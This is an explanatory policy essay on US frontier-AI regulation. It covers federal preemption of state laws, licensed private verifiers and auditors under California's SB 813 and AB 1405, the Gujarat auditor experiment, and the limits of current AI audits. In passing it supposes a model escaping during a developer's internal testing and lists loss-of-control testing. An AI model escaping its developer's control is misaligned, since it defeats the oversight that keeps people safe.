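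Democrats will control the House from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan's office described a new version of the FRONTIER Act's preemption provision, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the president could still veto any AI law. Passing one will therefore probably require some Republican support.

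### Costs and conflicting duties

Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't afford to follow 50 sets of rules. Nobody can yet measure the cost of complying with all three frontier laws, because two of them don't take effect until January 2027. Lawyers also interpret the same statutes differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) emphasises that a common model is emerging.

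State laws can differ without conflicting, because two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. For example, if California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to report an incident, reporting it to all three within 72 hours of learning of it meets the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois and California's 15-day deadline. The developer must send more reports than it would under a single law. One framework could also satisfy all three laws if it met the most demanding version of each requirement.

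The laws also exclude most small companies. A start-up that adapts someone else's model will rarely use close to 10²⁶ operations, and the requirements for frameworks and audits apply only above $500 million in revenue. Even the top penalty of $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue. The cost argument is stronger against laws without a size threshold, such as California's rule on training data, which also applies to start-ups and open-source developers.

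Counting bills can overstate the problem, because few proposals become legal duties. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers selected bills in five states. In its section on civil liberties and consumer protection, 29 of 37 entries had failed by 3 August, governors had vetoed two, and six Californian bills were undecided. Across all its topics, the tracker listed only four enacted measures, of which two were versions of the RAISE Act and a third ordered a study in Virginia. The tracker omits Colorado, Texas and Utah, so it is not a national count.

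The clearest duplication is in administration. New York and Illinois will both charge large developers a share of the cost of running their programmes, and each state will need its own experts. Both acts partly address the duplication by accepting compliance with federal rules. New York can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, and Illinois can do the same for its whole act if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. This does not require preemption, but the federal rule must be strong enough. The June draft's 15-day deadline would probably not count as equivalent to a 72-hour deadline.

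### Who should decide

A more fundamental objection is that a few states can set policy for the whole country. New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, and a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for New York. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). People in Texas may therefore use models shaped by the laws of other states, whose legislators they can't vote out.

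This is a serious accountability problem, although current laws mainly require documents and procedures and let developers choose their own safeguards. It would become much more serious if one state required a licence before release. Illinois accepted a similar argument within its own borders when it passed SB 315, which forbids cities to regulate frontier models.

Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has had years to act. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. The federal drafts borrow heavily from state laws, which supports the case for letting states go first. If the ten-year moratorium had passed in 2025, California might never have written the text that Congress is now copying.

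The federal government has intervened in AI safety even without action from Congress. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock argues that such improvised decisions, made without due process for the company, show why a federal statute is necessary. State laws can't substitute for one because states don't run the country's export controls or intelligence agencies.

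Bullock also doubts that states have the capacity to supervise frontier developers. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but its agency has no explicit power to write those standards, and auditors may compete for business by being lenient. The June draft would have raised the authorised budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation from the current $15 million a year to $100 million. Money and rule-making power would probably improve the audits if the administration in office wanted the centre to use them.

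State laws are a backup in case a federal statute does not protect people adequately. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal statute would provide some of the same protection, because they could sue when federal officials would not. But they could enforce only what the statute requires, so if its safeguards proved too weak, only separate state laws could require more.

### A federal minimum or a federal ceiling

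A federal floor sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling prevents them from going further. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the June draft would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling.

If Congress enacted the June draft's duties as a floor instead of a ceiling, every large developer would need a check by a licensed organisation every six months, which would replace Illinois's weaker annual audit. New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. Under current state laws, a floor would burden developers only slightly more than a ceiling, mainly by requiring them to report some incidents to those two states up to 12 days earlier.

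The difference would grow if states passed stricter laws later. A floor would let California respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, but it would also let California impose a mistaken rule that burdens developers everywhere. A ceiling would block both the useful response and the mistaken rule. The June draft's three-year limit would have reduced the risk that a bad rule would stay in place, although models can change a great deal in three years.

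"More protective" is also hard to define. A 72-hour deadline warns officials sooner than a 15-day one, but the earlier report may contain less information. An annual audit that tests safeguards could protect people better than a paperwork check every six months. Congress would need to name an agency or court to make these comparisons, or companies could spend years in litigation without knowing which rule applied.

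The local-or-uniform model favours common rules for frontier models, especially as the three states' similar laws suggest that they want much the same thing. This doesn't by itself justify a federal ceiling now, because federal audits are untested and a floor would let states add stricter rules if the federal ones proved weak. The case for national uniformity is weaker for uses such as hiring and prescribing, where the states' approaches vary much more.

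## Private verifiers licensed by governments

Illinois will make large frontier developers hire private auditors, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have made them hire licensed ones. Some scholars want to build a system of regulation around such organisations. A government would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license several private verifiers, which would compete to work out how to test for those outcomes. The EU already leaves technical detail to private standards bodies, but those bodies don't compete for customers and have no licence that could be revoked.

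### How a regulatory market works

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this design a regulatory market. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) contains an early version, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the latest. For AI hiring tools, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a tool must not produce differences between groups of applicants that would break American employment discrimination law.
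2. The government licenses several verifiers, which can be companies or non-profits. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each verifier turns the outcome into specific requirements, such as a test on past applications and a limit on how far selection rates may differ.
4. Every developer must hire a licensed verifier and meet its requirements, but can switch to another. A developer without one faces penalties.
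5. The government keeps checking whether the verifiers' methods achieve the outcome, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any verifier that falls short.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark add that governments could authorise verifiers to fine their customers.

Hadfield objects that when governments leave the details to better-informed companies and industry-led standards bodies, private parties decide how much risk the public should bear. A regulatory market would return that decision to governments and leave the technical work to verifiers. Unlike public agencies, verifiers could also raise private capital to develop better tests.

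The closest American precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers. A federal agency supervises it and must approve its rules. But it has no competitors, so its record can't show whether competition between verifiers would work.

Verifiers are supposed to compete on cost and methods but not on safety standards, because they must all achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. That works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can compare the crash rate of driverless cars with that of human drivers. For biological weapons, Hadfield's example of an outcome is that an AI model must not make a terrorist group more likely to be able to build one than it would be with other tools. Attacks with such weapons are too rare for the government to measure this by counting them, so it would have to judge the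 verifier's tests instead, which would take much of the expertise it lacks. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for common, measurable harms than for catastrophes.

Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained and tested each model, and businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered one. A register would help a regulatory market by showing the government which developers need a verifier. The government could also take a dangerous model off the market quickly by suspending its registration.

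### Ball's voluntary version

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that passed a yearly audit would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when other people misused its models. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud pensioners, for instance, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would not cover developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as the model escaping during internal testing.

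Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate people for frauds that others commit by phone. Without some protection from liability, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first safety standards for AI, based on whichever cases reached them. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money that tort cases award, compared with 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

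In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball argues for private governance on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to govern AI, so the first rules will probably be wrong. Private bodies, he argues, can experiment more freely than governments because they cannot imprison anyone. He acknowledges that trusting the AI field to help govern itself is a risk, but considers it worth taking.

The proposal should make it easier to fit rules to different cases, since verifiers could specialise, for example in open-weight models or in start-ups that adapt other companies' models. It would do less to constrain unwilling developers, which could stay out, though they could still be sued.

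Accountability to victims is a bigger problem. The defrauded pensioners would lose a possible source of compensation, and Ball's outline includes no compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries. The telephone comparison is also imperfect, because an AI developer can train a model to refuse many harmful requests, while a telephone company can't easily stop a fraudulent call. Ball also suggests weaker protections for developers. One would cover only harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Another would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise.

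### California's two laws

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's proposal. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how legislators reduced developers' legal protection over successive versions. In the first, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat an injury claim by showing that its model was certified. In the next, certification created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, as in Ball's weaker alternative, but legislators later removed that too.

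California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO must have enough technical expertise and must not be controlled by the companies it assesses. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a jury can consider that the system passed an audit, but this is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

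The final law explicitly does not require any company to hire an IVO. The table compares it with the two proposals.

| | Hadfield's regulatory market | Ball's proposal | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a verifier? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the government approve verifiers? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | The government | Each verifier | The law doesn't settle this |
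| What does a developer gain by passing? | Good standing with the regulator | Protection from claims over users' misuse | A court may take the audit into account |

SB 813 thus creates a supply of approved verifiers but very little demand for them. Demand would have to come from customers, insurers or other laws. The public may also learn little from the audits. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and changes to its governance and funding, but the law doesn't require these reports to include its findings.

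Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. The law, as described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work, must keep records for ten years, and must tell the audited company what they could not examine. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the register.

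An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans this only during the audit, so an auditor could still hope for a job afterwards. The state will also have to pay for supervision. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, reports that the agency estimated this would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

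#### Trade groups' objections

Most recorded objections concern earlier drafts. The version legislators considered in July 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that California's definition of best practice might conflict with other states'.

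Supporters replied that a standing commission could update standards faster than legislators could amend a statute. But the final law has no commission and no safety standards of its own. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Where practicable, the agency must also follow existing auditing standards and accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes.

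These changes address much of the trade groups' criticism, but verifiers still have no common definition of success. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when expectations are defined. Bogen still considers the laws a first step towards requiring more audits. OpenAI also welcomed the laws, though it would prefer a federal requirement.

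Trade groups had earlier opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no rules for auditors' conduct. That was a reasonable objection to making audits compulsory immediately, and also a reason to create a register of auditors and rules on their independence first, as California has now done.

#### Other states

Virginia has ordered only a study of licensing private verifiers. TechNet's list of similar efforts includes a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and a proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs) in Ohio's HB 628.

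AI verifiers have not yet produced results under any of these laws. Illinois's mandatory audits begin in January 2028. California's agency has until that same month to publish its criteria, and an IVO's first annual report can't come until 12 months after its designation. If the agency publishes at the deadline, those reports will not appear before 2029.

### When the customer pays the verifier

A verifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please them. Hadfield replies that a lenient verifier risks losing its licence and therefore its whole business, and that public regulators also have reasons to favour industry, such as the hope of a later job there. Hadfield concludes that capture is probably no more likely with private verifiers than with public regulators.

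How well the threat of losing a licence works depends on the chance of discovery and on how many customers the verifier has. Suppose each customer brings in $1 million of profit a year and will leave if it fails an audit. A verifier with ten customers earns $9 million if it fails one of them. If it passes that customer's unsafe system instead, it earns $10 million, or nothing if the government finds out and withdraws its licence. A purely self-interested verifier will therefore be honest only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If it has two customers, the chance must be above 50%.

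Frontier AI has so few developers that competing verifiers would have only a few customers each, and so would have less to lose than larger verifiers if their licences were withdrawn. But a government may hesitate to close a larger verifier on which half the industry depends. Under Ball's proposal, withdrawing a verifier's licence would also end the legal protection of all its customers, including careful ones. Ball intends this to make developers avoid lenient verifiers, but it could also make the government reluctant to withdraw a licence.

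#### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep paid auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet some sold audits for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the pollution readings.

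Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, reports that 233 of the plants were in the treatment group. The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new system changed four things:

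- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at plants they were auditing under the old one at the time, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

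Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly, since the regulator reserved such penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

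This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

#### How California's safeguards compare

| Safeguard | New system in Gujarat | SB 813 |
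|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The company, at market rates |
| Can the fee depend on the findings? | No, only on accuracy | No |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Yes, 20% of readings | The law doesn't require it |
| Does accuracy raise the auditor's pay? | Yes, in the second year | No |

SB 813's main protections (rules on independence and the threat of losing official status) resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. A ban on paying for a favourable result is useful, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a more lenient verifier next year. California's AB 1405 adds some protection by preventing auditors from punishing employees who report misconduct to the state.

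Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would apply this lesson directly, but it would also remove most of the competition for customers on which regulatory markets depend. A developer that can't choose its verifier can't reward one for inventing a cheaper or better test. A compromise would let developers choose but have a second team repeat a random sample of every verifier's tests. Nobody knows whether repeat tests would be enough without the other three changes. California's agency could still try repeat tests, since SB 813 lets it add to the minimum criteria for designation.

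### What audits can establish now

Even an honest verifier needs tests that work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to check leading developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. Ball and a Fathom staff member are among the proposal's many contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim.

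The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

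An audit today therefore can't rule out that a developer has hidden something important. Hadfield adds that an auditor can send a chatbot many test messages to see whether it encourages self-harm, but can't easily tell whether the company changes the model afterwards. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same place and measure the same pollutant, whereas a second team testing an AI model may find that the model has changed, and experts may not agree on what a good result would be.

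To account for changing models, Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, with automatic monitoring between full audits. They also want companies and governments to fund research and early trials of the higher levels. Hadfield expects a market for verification to attract investment in better tests. These are plausible ways to improve audits, but they don't show what audits can establish now.

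Anthropic's position has changed in a similar debate about timing. In 2024 the company argued that developers and governments should learn what to require by trying out third-party tests. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a power to block unsafe models, because he believed the risks had become real. Greater danger makes testing more urgent without making the tests more reliable, so a government that blocked models based on their results would have to accept that it would sometimes block safe models and allow unsafe ones.

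Audits can already check many simpler claims, such as a company's claim that it restricts access to its model weights, ran the tests it reported, or followed its own safety framework. Inspectors of American nuclear plants similarly examine how well operators run them. Requiring audits of such claims by law seems justified now. The full protection from misuse lawsuits that Ball proposes would be premature, because victims would lose the right to sue before anyone could show that certification made misuse less likely. SB 813's rule that courts may consider an audit but need not accept it suits the current state of the tests much better.
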